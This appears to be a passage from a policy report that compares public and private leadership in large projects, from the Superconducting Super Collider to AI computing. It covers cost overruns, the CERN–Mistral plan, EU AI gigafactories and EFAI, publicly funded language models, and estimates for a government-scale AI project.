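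The cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. The government had counted on foreign contributions, but other countries had little say in the design and offered little money. The Cold War had ended, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. The project also competed with other public programmes for money. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved NASA's space station by a single vote, and the next day it voted to stop funding the SSC.

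By the time Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The laboratory had about 2,000 staff. Some moved to other physics laboratories, and others took jobs in software or finance. The machine's lack of rivals did not protect the jobs of researchers who had moved to Texas to work on it.

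The LHC, which CERN's members approved in December 1994, was also well over budget by 2001. CERN took out a loan, cut other work and delayed the start, but the members did not cancel the project. The LHC survived partly because of the treaty and partly because it was cheaper from the beginning, since CERN could reuse an existing tunnel. The United States later contributed $531 million to the machine and its detectors, about a quarter of what it had spent on the SSC.

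### CERN turns to Mistral for AI

CERN now needs skills that its collider does not automatically attract. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that develops large AI models. CERN says the two aim to build a Large Physics Model, trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. It would be the first foundation model for collider physics. Developers train a foundation model once on a large body of data and then use it for many tasks.

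CERN now uses a chain of specialised programs to work out from a detector's signals which particles a collision produced. The new model would learn the whole chain. It could also flag unexpected signals and help physicists compare designs for future detectors. CERN has about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of LHC data and expects an upgrade around 2030 to increase the number of collisions tenfold.

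CERN says it contributes expertise in physics, scientific data and large-scale computing, while Mistral contributes leadership in training large models. CERN has prestige and computing experience, and its physicists have used machine learning for many years, but it has still chosen to work with a company on a very large model.

CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 helps to explain why it chose Mistral. The strategy lists scarce skills and pressure on the workforce among the factors that now limit CERN's performance, and makes hiring and keeping people with AI skills a priority. CERN plans to develop its own AI mainly where its needs are unusual, and to adopt outside products elsewhere. It will buy services or use partners such as EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, for advanced hardware it lacks. The strategy also favours partnerships that strengthen industry in CERN's member states,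 so CERN may have chosen Mistral partly because it is European.

The agreement is still only a plan. Neither side has announced a budget or a timetable, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). It is therefore better evidence of which skills CERN wants from a partner than of how well such a partnership works.

Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's vice-president of AI for engineering, represented the company in the announcement. He wrote his doctoral thesis on data from one of CERN's experiments and later co-founded Emmi AI, a start-up that applies AI to physics (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). Mistral agreed to buy Emmi in May, according to *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (Mistral AI, 2026). CERN helped to train Brandstetter but now has access to his skills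 through a company.

The day after CERN's agreement with Mistral, Sascha Caron, a researcher at the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, called for large and rapid investment in European AI infrastructure, as Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* reports. Nikhef is about to introduce Mistral's system for its own work.

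## What decided the lead in these cases

No company tried to overtake the Manhattan Project or CERN, but companies did try in the other five cases, with very different results. The table compares all seven cases on five features that might explain who led.

| Case | Could a company sell the product early? | Who owned the key machines and data? | Could the public body reorganise quickly? | Did governments build or buy? | Legal monopoly? | Who led? |
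|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Yes, by subscription | Both sides bought the same machines; public data were free | Yes | Built | No | Speed: agreed tie. Completeness and access: public |
| Launch | Yes | SpaceX owned its rockets; NASA built some of the pads | Yes for cargo, no for the SLS | Both | No | Price and number of flights: SpaceX. Crewed Moon flights: NASA |
| Fusion | No | Each side owned its machines; most data came from public ones | ITER could not | Mostly built | No | Fusion results: public. New money: companies |
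| Vaccines | Yes, to governments | Companies owned most factories; key patents were shared | Yes in the US | US bought; Russia and Cuba built | No, apart from patents | First approval: state producers. First convincing trial and most doses: Pfizer-BioNTech |
| Weather | Yes | Both had chips; the public centre made the training data | Yes | Built | No | Accuracy: Google, by about half a day |
| Manhattan Project | No | Government | Yes | Built, through contractors | From 1946 | No private rival |
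| CERN | No | CERN and its partner institutes | Slowly | Built | No | No private rival |

### Five explanations and the cases against them

A bigger budget seems to explain the lead in only some of these cases. Money mattered most when there was no cheap way to do the work, as with the atomic bomb. The genome race also fits, since the public side caught up after its funders added money. Space launch is the strongest evidence against the budget explanation. A single launch of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), including the crew capsule and ground systems, costs about ten times what SpaceX spent on developing Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9 together. In weather forecasting, a public body got close to Google with a training run that cost about as much as a car.

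Speed of decision-making fits more of the cases. The Human Genome Project changed its goal and moved most of the work to five centres, and Europe's weather centre had its own AI model running ten months after Google presented GraphCast. ITER could not change the type of magnet it had chosen. But the vaccine race shows that quick decisions are not enough. Russia approved Sputnik V almost four months before Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine, then struggled to manufacture the second dose. The genome project and the weather centre could act on their decisions because they could buy what they needed or use what was already published.

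Early revenue helps explain SpaceX's success, since cargo contracts kept the company in business and Starlink now pays for most of its growth. The genome race is the strongest evidence against this explanation. Celera had data to sell long before the sequence was complete, but the public project was giving away much the same data. Fusion companies have also raised over $14 billion without selling any electricity, so investment can substitute for revenue for quite a long time.

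Openness seems to have won the genome race for the public side, because free data undermined Celera's business and gave scientists what they wanted. In weather forecasting, openness at first hurt the public centre, because companies used its free data to overtake it. The centre caught up most of the way after the companies published their methods. In both fields, openness mainly helped whoever was behind, making leads smaller and shorter without deciding who held them.

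Political control over the work slowed several projects. Congress told NASA to reuse Shuttle contracts, and the members of ITER and the European Space Agency wanted work for their own firms. China's launch industry is the main counterexample, because a state-owned group raised the country's launch rate about sixfold in 15 years. That group has only one government to satisfy, as the Manhattan Project did. The delays therefore seem to come more from dividing the work among many funders or districts than from state ownership.

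Public projects did best against companies when they could change their plans and could buy or copy what their rivals were using. They did worst when earlier agreements had fixed both the design and the suppliers.

### How long a lead in spending lasts

Even a large public budget can lose its advantage quickly if a rival's spending grows faster. Suppose a government spends *B* a year and its rival spends *R*, and that these sums grow at continuous rates *p* and *r*. After *t* years the government spends *B*e^(*pt*) and the rival *R*e^(*rt*). Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

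*t* = ln(*B*/*R*) ÷ (*r* − *p*).

If a government starts with ten times its rival's budget and never raises it, a rival that doubles its spending every year catches up in about 3.3 years. That figure is ln 10 (2.303) divided by the rival's continuous growth rate, ln 2 (0.693). The table shows results for other numbers.

| Public advantage at the start | Public spending each year | Rival's spending each year | Years until they are equal |
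|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Flat | Grows 20% | 12.6 |
| 10 times | Flat | Doubles | 3.3 |
| 10 times | Grows 20% | Doubles | 4.5 |
| 100 times | Flat | Doubles | 6.6 |
| 10 times | Flat | Grows 3.5 times | 1.8 |

The last row uses the rate at which the cost of developing a frontier AI model grows. Growth in spending matters more than the starting budget. If a rival doubles its spending every year, a government with a flat budget stays ahead only 3.3 years longer by starting with 100 times the rival's budget instead of 10 times.

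The formula compares what the two sides spend in a given year, but machines, data and experience build up over time. With a tenfold advantage, a flat budget and a rival that doubles yearly, the rival's total spending since the start catches up only after about 5.2 years. Greater efficiency on the rival's side shortens the lead. If the rival gets twice as much from each dollar, it catches up a year earlier, and if it gets ten times as much, the public side starts with no advantage.

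Spending alone does not determine results in fusion. In the year to July 2026, companies raised more than five times what the US government spends annually on its main fusion research programme, yet only a government machine has passed a gain of 1. Private spending can also stop growing as soon as investors lose interest, which projections based on a constant growth rate do not account for.

### Do public projects overspend more?

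Both public and private megaprojects go over budget, so we can't assume from overruns alone that governments waste more money than companies and need larger budgets to keep level. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost $1 billion or more, go over budget. The privately owned Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than planned.

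*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, covering 11,011 government and business projects of 23 types. It compares final costs, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. About 51% of the projects went over budget, far fewer than nine in ten, although many projects in the dataset were too small to count as megaprojects. The table shows six of the types.

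| Type of project | Number of projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Averages don't show all of the risk. Fewer than a fifth of the information technology projects went more than 50% over budget, so this minority must account for much of the average overrun.

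Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far builders can repeat one standard part, such as a solar cell. Builders learn from each repetition, and a fault in one part need not affect the others. By contrast, most nuclear power plants are made to order. The explanation is plausible, but solar farms also differ from nuclear plants in size, safety rules and technical difficulty. The statistical test cannot easily separate these causes because it compared two broad groups of projects instead of measuring how repeatable each project was.

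Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) make a similar argument about space in *How to Solve Big Problems*. They compared 181 NASA missions with 22 by SpaceX, which they say builds on a platform, a shared design that it reuses and improves. NASA's missions took about 82 months from the decision to build until launch, and SpaceX's took about 49. Cost overruns averaged 90% for the 118 NASA missions with cost data and 1% for 16 SpaceX missions.

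The overrun figures make SpaceX's advantage over NASA look larger than it is. NASA's overruns are measured against its own estimate when it approved a mission, while SpaceX's compare what the customer finally paid with the contract price. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer's bill should barely change even if SpaceX's own costs double. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the different starting points favour SpaceX, but argue that they can't explain such a large gap.

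They also say their results are about platforms, not private ownership, and that SpaceX owes its existence to NASA's contracts. But in their sample, SpaceX flew all the platform missions and NASA flew all the one-off ones, so the data cannot separate the effect of platforms from the effect of private ownership.

An older study, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2004), compared cost overruns on 15 bridges and tunnels by type of owner. The average overrun was 34% for four private projects, 110% for three owned by state-owned companies, and 23% for eight under ordinary public ownership. With so few projects, the difference between private and ordinary public ownership could easily be due to chance. The study suggests that state-owned companies may do badly because they face neither full public scrutiny nor competition.

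Flyvbjerg and colleagues had better evidence on project duration. Among 101 transport projects that took less than 13 years, each extra year between the decision to build and opening was associated with an additional 4.6 percentage points of cost overrun. But duration explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns, and trouble with a project can cause both delay and extra cost.

### What the critics dispute

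Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticised an earlier paper by the same three authors, which had blamed overruns on excessive optimism and deception. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, summarises the argument. The critics said that the paper's 258 projects, built in 20 countries between 1910 and 1998, were not a representative sample, and that governments decide to build at different stages of planning. They thought changes to the plans explained more of the overruns than lying did. They also cited an Australian study of 836 projects in which only 34% went over budget.

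Flyvbjerg replied that his team had admitted from the start that the sample was probably unrepresentative, and that a later study of 2,062 projects had confirmed the results. He does not consider changes to the plans the root cause, because planners keep underestimating how many there will be. In a formal reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) accused the critics of mixing estimates from different stages.

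The critics are right that an overrun does not prove that anyone lied. Suppose three projects will each cost €100 million, and honest estimates put them at €80 million, €100 million and €120 million. The estimates are correct on average, but if the government approves only projects estimated below €90 million, it will build just the first and go 25% over budget. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, offers another explanation that doesn't depend on lying. Governments effectively commit to projects before properly assessing the costs and benefits, and then have less incentive to look for cheaper designs. This early commitment also gives a project's supporters more reason to lie.

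Even if nobody disputed the overrun figures, they would be weak evidence of who leads, because they compare a project with its original plans rather than with a rival. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times an early estimate and still produced the first atomic bomb.

### When a government should do the work itself

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. In their mathematical model, no contract can cover every aspect of quality. A manager can put effort into cutting costs, which may harm quality, or into improving quality. A contractor can cut costs without permission but has to persuade the government to pay for improvements, while a public manager needs permission for both.

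Suppose a manager could save €10 million in a way that does €8 million of damage, and finding the saving takes €3 million worth of effort. Society would lose €1 million overall. A contractor would do it anyway, because it would keep the saving while the government bore the damage. A public manager would have to bargain with the government over the net gain of €2 million, and half of that would not repay the effort.

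Suppose the manager could also make a quality improvement worth €10 million after production costs, with effort that costs the manager €4 million. In the model, the two sides split the gain from a new agreement equally. The contractor gets €5 million, so it makes the improvement. A public manager has a weaker bargaining position, because the government could carry out part of the idea with someone else in charge. If the public manager can expect only €2.5 million, the improvement won't happen.

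The contractor's two decisions together leave society €5 million better off, while the public manager changes nothing. If the improvement were not possible, the public manager would be the better choice by €1 million. A public manager who was too valuable to replace would also be the better choice by €1 million. That manager would get €5 million for the improvement, and society would gain €6 million because nobody would make the harmful saving.

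Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should usually buy weapons from companies, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are valuable. They would keep the armed forces and foreign policy in public hands, because a government cannot foresee everything it will want from them and a private owner could demand more money in an emergency.

Cargo flights to the space station resemble the weapons example, since NASA could easily check whether the supplies had arrived. In the genome race, the quality most at risk was free access to the data. A government could have required that access in a contract with Celera, so the model does not prove that the government had to do the sequencing itself.

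The model does not explain the SLS well. It assumes that outsiders cannot verify a supplier's costs, which rules out cost-plus contracts. It largely leaves out competition between suppliers, though the authors expect that to strengthen the case for contractors. They also argue that politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs will keep too much work inside the government, but Congress protected SLS jobs through contracts with private companies.

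### The contracts behind America's wartime research

A government can also pay many outside teams instead of choosing between one public laboratory and one company. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development did this on a large scale during the Second World War. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat point out that people who want a new wartime-style effort often cite the Manhattan Project, but the bomb began as one of the office's dozens of programmes. They think parts of its approach are still useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against applying the lessons of the war too widely.

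In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded to study the funding's postwar effects. The money helped create clusters of high-technology industry around the country, with more new firms and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that public research money can have large spillovers, but it doesn't show that a public body keeps its lead, because much of the later benefit went to private firms.

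### How far the comparison can go

Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and there are only seven cases, so several explanations can fit the table equally well. Some answers also depend on hindsight. For example, it is easier to call the genome project quick to reorganise because its reorganisation worked. The cases are also famous, so they probably include too many dramatic contests and too few public projects that deterred companies from competing at all.

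The result also depends on where the line between public and private is drawn. SpaceX officially provided about 53% of the $850 million that it and NASA spent developing its cargo service. But if more than $29 million of SpaceX's share came from NASA's advance payments for deliveries, most of the development money was public.

The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine is even harder to classify, because a university designed it and a company organised its production. The two sides were nearly level on doses supplied by the end of 2021 if it counts as a public project, but companies were far ahead if it counts as private.

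## Public and private computing power for AI in 2026

Public projects kept up with companies in genome sequencing and weather forecasting because they could buy or copy what their rivals used. Governments can buy the same AI chips as companies, but companies now buy far more of them than any public programme does.

### The size of the gap

Until a few years ago, public laboratories ran many of the leading AI machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. If both rates continued, the public share would fall from 20% in 2025 to about 10% in 2027. These shares are rough, because companies do not disclose all their machines.

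*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies will spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion. Some of this money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The spending is reducing the companies' cash flow and worrying investors, so it may not keep growing at this rate.

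Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would provide the same amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
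| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million by May 2026, so most AI chips were being used for other work. But OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

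The AI data centre in operation with the most electrical power is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has less power, about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first by computing capacity.

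### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union's main public AI machines belong to its AI factories, centres that offer outside users supercomputer time, training and technical help. The Commission chose the first seven sites in December 2024, at a cost of €1.5 billion split equally between the EU and the host countries (Agence Europe's *EU launches first “AI Factories” to accelerate innovation and development in Europe*). There are now 19 AI factories.

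Each planned gigafactory will house about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as an existing AI factory, according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The Commission first planned four, then five, and in July 2026 it invited bids for seven. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that governments will provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. That averages about €4.3 billion per site, in line with the Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion.

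The €10 billion in public funding is a ceiling, and only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Even the full amount, about $11.5 billion, is less than the four American companies spend in six days in 2026.

The bidders are groups of companies with government support. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, are competing in Germany, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are also backing plans for the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

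Under this report's definition, the gigafactories would count as private, because companies would put up most of the money and run them. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical commentary, describes the public money as guaranteed demand. Governments would buy computing time in advance, much as they bought Covid-19 vaccines. They would get access to a large machine without running it, but the operators would also need paying customers, who would use much of the capacity.

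If each gigafactory used chips like those planned for Colossus 2, which are each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, one site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents and all seven would have about 1.75 million. For €30 billion, Europe would get about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, spread over seven sites.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Unlike the gigafactories, which would serve many users, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is meant to supply one laboratory. The Élysée lists its founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding is over €1 billion and the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

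EFAI will be a non-profit organisation, so it cannot pay profits to its backers. That status does not determine who will choose the research or how much influence private donors will have. An advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

The private pledges of €800 million over five years come to €160 million a year. The public contribution is harder to value, but the promised 100 million GPU-hours a year would cost about $300 million at a market rental price of $3 an hour, which is more than the private money. The headline figure of over €1 billion therefore probably leaves out most of the computing time or values it well below the market price.

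About 11,400 chips running nonstop could supply that much time, but real machines stop for repairs and between jobs. If the chips were busy 80% of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300.

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. EFAI would have about 1.3% of that if its chips were as fast as H100s, and about 3.3% if they were 2.5 times as fast. By the time EFAI opens, OpenAI will probably be using far more.

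But EFAI seems to be planning a different approach from OpenAI's. It will study new kinds of AI design, such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes similar priorities, including AI agents, robotics and learning by trial and error, for what appears to be an earlier version of the plan.

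This is a sensible choice for a laboratory with limited computing power, because testing a new idea can take little of it. In 2017 Google's researchers trained the larger version of their original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips, and EFAI could run thousands of experiments of that size. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and finding out which ones do takes a large machine. If EFAI publishes a design that works, as an open laboratory would, companies could be first to train a frontier model with it, and European researchers would not have the best model despite having made the discovery.

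### Programmes in the United States and Asia

The US government started the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models so that researchers can use them together. The department owns some of the world's fastest computers, but it is relying on companies for much of the AI hardware. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at the department's Argonne laboratory near Chicago. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements to work on the mission.

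The Genesis Mission therefore partners with the leading AI companies instead of trying to overtake them. It also focuses on science, such as fusion and new materials, rather than general-purpose models.

American universities have less computing power. In January 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, using computing time from government agencies and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, but most need far less computing power than training a frontier model does.

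South Korea has one of the largest public programmes relative to the country's size. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country, over 50,000 of them for government projects and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The government also runs a contest to develop a Korean foundation model. In August 2025 it gave five teams chips, data and money, with some to be dropped after regular evaluations. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. The contest works much like a milestone contract, except that the teams also compete with one another.

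India's government mostly rents computing power from private companies, which provide more than 38,000 chips under its IndiaAI Mission. The mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years and subsidises the chips' use by start-ups and researchers, who pay less than a dollar an hour. Japan built its own machine, ABCI 3.0, which has about 6,100 chips.

| Machine or programme | AI chips | Who runs the machines | Stage |
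|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,100 | Public institute | Opened in 2025 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | Public university | Opened in 2024 |
| EFAI | Equal to 11,400 | Public computing centres | Due in 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 | Companies | Open to users |
| South Korea's government projects | Over 50,000 | Government and companies | Announced in 2025 |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 | Public laboratory, with companies | Announced in 2025 |
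| One European gigafactory | About 100,000 | Companies | Call opened in 2026 |

China is hard to place in this table because state-owned telephone companies, local governments and private firms all build AI data centres there, often together. State support has not overcome China's shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls have made worse. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

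### Why chip counts understate the gap

Public machines usually have many users. The planned LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland belongs to a group of six countries, and its services are free for start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies, according to LUMI AI Factory's *Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (2026). Sharing benefits these users but makes it difficult to train a very large model. If 50 teams divided a 100,000-chip gigafactory equally, each would have 2,000 chips. A run of 56 million GPU-hours, enough for the 10^26 operations of a recent frontier model, would take one team over three years on its share of the chips, or about 23 days on the whole site.

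A public body can reserve most of a supercomputer for one project, but then it has to turn other users away. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer also produces the national weather forecast, which cannot be delayed until a language model finishes training.

Other public machines were built for different work. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 processors that could train AI models, but the US government bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. These simulations need very precise arithmetic, while AI training runs faster with less precision, so the best machine for one is rarely the best value for the other.

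Public buying is also slow. The Commission chose Finland as a site in December 2024, but the €388 million order for LUMI-AI came about 20 months later, in August 2026. Elon Musk's AI company built the first Colossus, which opened with 100,000 chips, in just over four months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that the French state-owned company Bull will build LUMI-AI with American AMD chips and European cooling and connections.

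Delay matters because the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which amounts to a sevenfold increase over 20 months. That pace may slow. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by the middle of 2028, a little over twice as much as New Carlisle has today. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, the largest site would then have about four times as much computing power as today's, compared with six times if the recent trend continued.

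Companies use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions, which a public research laboratory need not do. Excluding that use roughly halves OpenAI's lead. But the computing power left for research also covers many experiments, which in 2024 took more of it than the final training runs. A public laboratory that had enough computing power for only one large run would have to get it right the first time, without the tests that companies use to avoid mistakes.

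### What publicly funded models have achieved

Governments have already paid for several large language models. France provided the supercomputer for BLOOM, which about a thousand researchers from many countries developed. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but came out two years later. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus.

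| Model | Main funder | Released | Parameters | GPU-hours for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | France | July 2022 | 176 billion | 1.1 million |
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 180 billion | 7 million |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | About 6 million |

Few company models are as open as Apertus. Its developers published the finished model, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which helps researchers study how training affects a model's behaviour. They excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the objection came after the text was collected. The training data covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

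Apertus was well behind the frontier. In the developers' own tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5% before its final training. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, from July 2024, scored 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, scored 69.8%. This suggests a lag of about a year behind freely available company models, but the tests are too easy to show the full gap. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus scored 65.8%. Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming, where the best company models were improving fastest.

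Limited computing power explains part of this. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, therefore needed 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 operations. A frontier training run in 2025 used about 16 times as many. With EFAI's promised GPU-hours, the Swiss team could have trained Apertus more than 15 times in a year.

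But computing power cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in December 2024 with 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than half of what Apertus used, and V3 was much stronger. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and its developers did not try to cover a thousand languages or follow the same data rules as Apertus. Even so, the comparison suggests that skilled engineers and good training methods can make up for a shortage of chips, at least for a company that aims to stay close behind the leaders.

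Falcon 180B came closer to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. At release it was the strongest freely available base model on a widely used ranking, and its developers placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A government with a clear goal had come within about a year of the leading company on rented chips. Staying that close was harder, and the institute's next models were much smaller.

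### Could a government close the gap by spending?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate what the United States could do with a national AI project on two annual budgets. The first, about $122 billion, matches the Manhattan Project's peak share of US economic output. The second, $244 billion, matches the Apollo programme's peak share of about 0.8%.

They assume that the project spends at the higher rate for three years, that four-fifths of the money goes to hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. By the third year, the project would own chips equivalent to about 17 million H100s. Running them for 100 days, with allowances for idle time and for faster, less precise arithmetic, would give about 1.2 × 10^29 operations, around 1,200 times as many as a frontier training run in 2025.

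A second method, based on Nvidia's expected chip sales in the United States, gives 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho conclude that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this power by directing new gas power stations to the project, at a cost of about $8 billion.

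The estimate dates from July 2025, and company spending has grown rapidly since then. A project at the Manhattan rate would now spend about a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, and one at the Apollo rate about a third. A public budget that starts below its rivals' and grows more slowly never catches up under the overtaking formula. The US government could still build a far larger machine than any single company has today, but it could no longer expect to outspend the companies combined.

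Berg and Ho's project also takes over much of the private sector's hardware. They estimate that putting existing machines under one organisation would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. The gain would be smaller by the more recent figures, because the five leading developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. Much of this hardware also serves customers, including around a billion users of OpenAI's products. The government would have to cut them off or keep serving them with chips it could otherwise use for its own model.

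Berg and Ho list other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to start such a project, but it would also interrupt the supply of chips. A sudden increase in demand would raise prices. Developers also usually test each step before taking a much larger one, so they would still need time to learn how to use a thousand times more computing power.

### Reserving chips or renting them

A government short of money or time could order suppliers to serve it first, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project and, under the Defense Production Act, for Covid-19 vaccines. The Act could put a public laboratory ahead of Nvidia's other customers within months. This would not increase the supply of chips, so the laboratory would get chips that companies had expected to receive. An American order also would not directly bind all of Nvidia's suppliers, because factories in Taiwan make most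 of its advanced chips and South Korean companies supply much of the memory.

Europe has much less power to do this because it makes no comparable AI chips. The European Commission hopes that steady orders from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design and eventually manufacture such chips, but this will not help a laboratory that opens in 2027. Europe also depends on American export policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, including Poland and Luxembourg, two of EFAI's founders. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

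Renting is the most practical way to get a large machine quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google even though their AI models compete with its own. A public laboratory could also rent, and would not be left owning old chips when faster ones appeared.

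Renting a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or about 174,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $4.6 billion a year at $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, although a large customer could negotiate a lower price. If OpenAI kept growing, a tenth of its computing power would cost more with each year of delay. Cloud companies also prefer customers who commit for several years, which is difficult for a public body whose budget a legislature approves every year.

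Most of the computing capacity that a European laboratory could rent belongs to American companies, so renting it would do little for a government that fears losing access to American AI. Renting from European suppliers would reduce that risk, but they have fewer machines and buy their chips from the same American designers.

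## Recruiting AI researchers into public bodies

Hiring AI researchers is harder for a public laboratory than renting chips, which it can do from any company that offers them. This is because public pay rules limit what the laboratory can offer researchers, and many people with the right experience own shares in its rivals.

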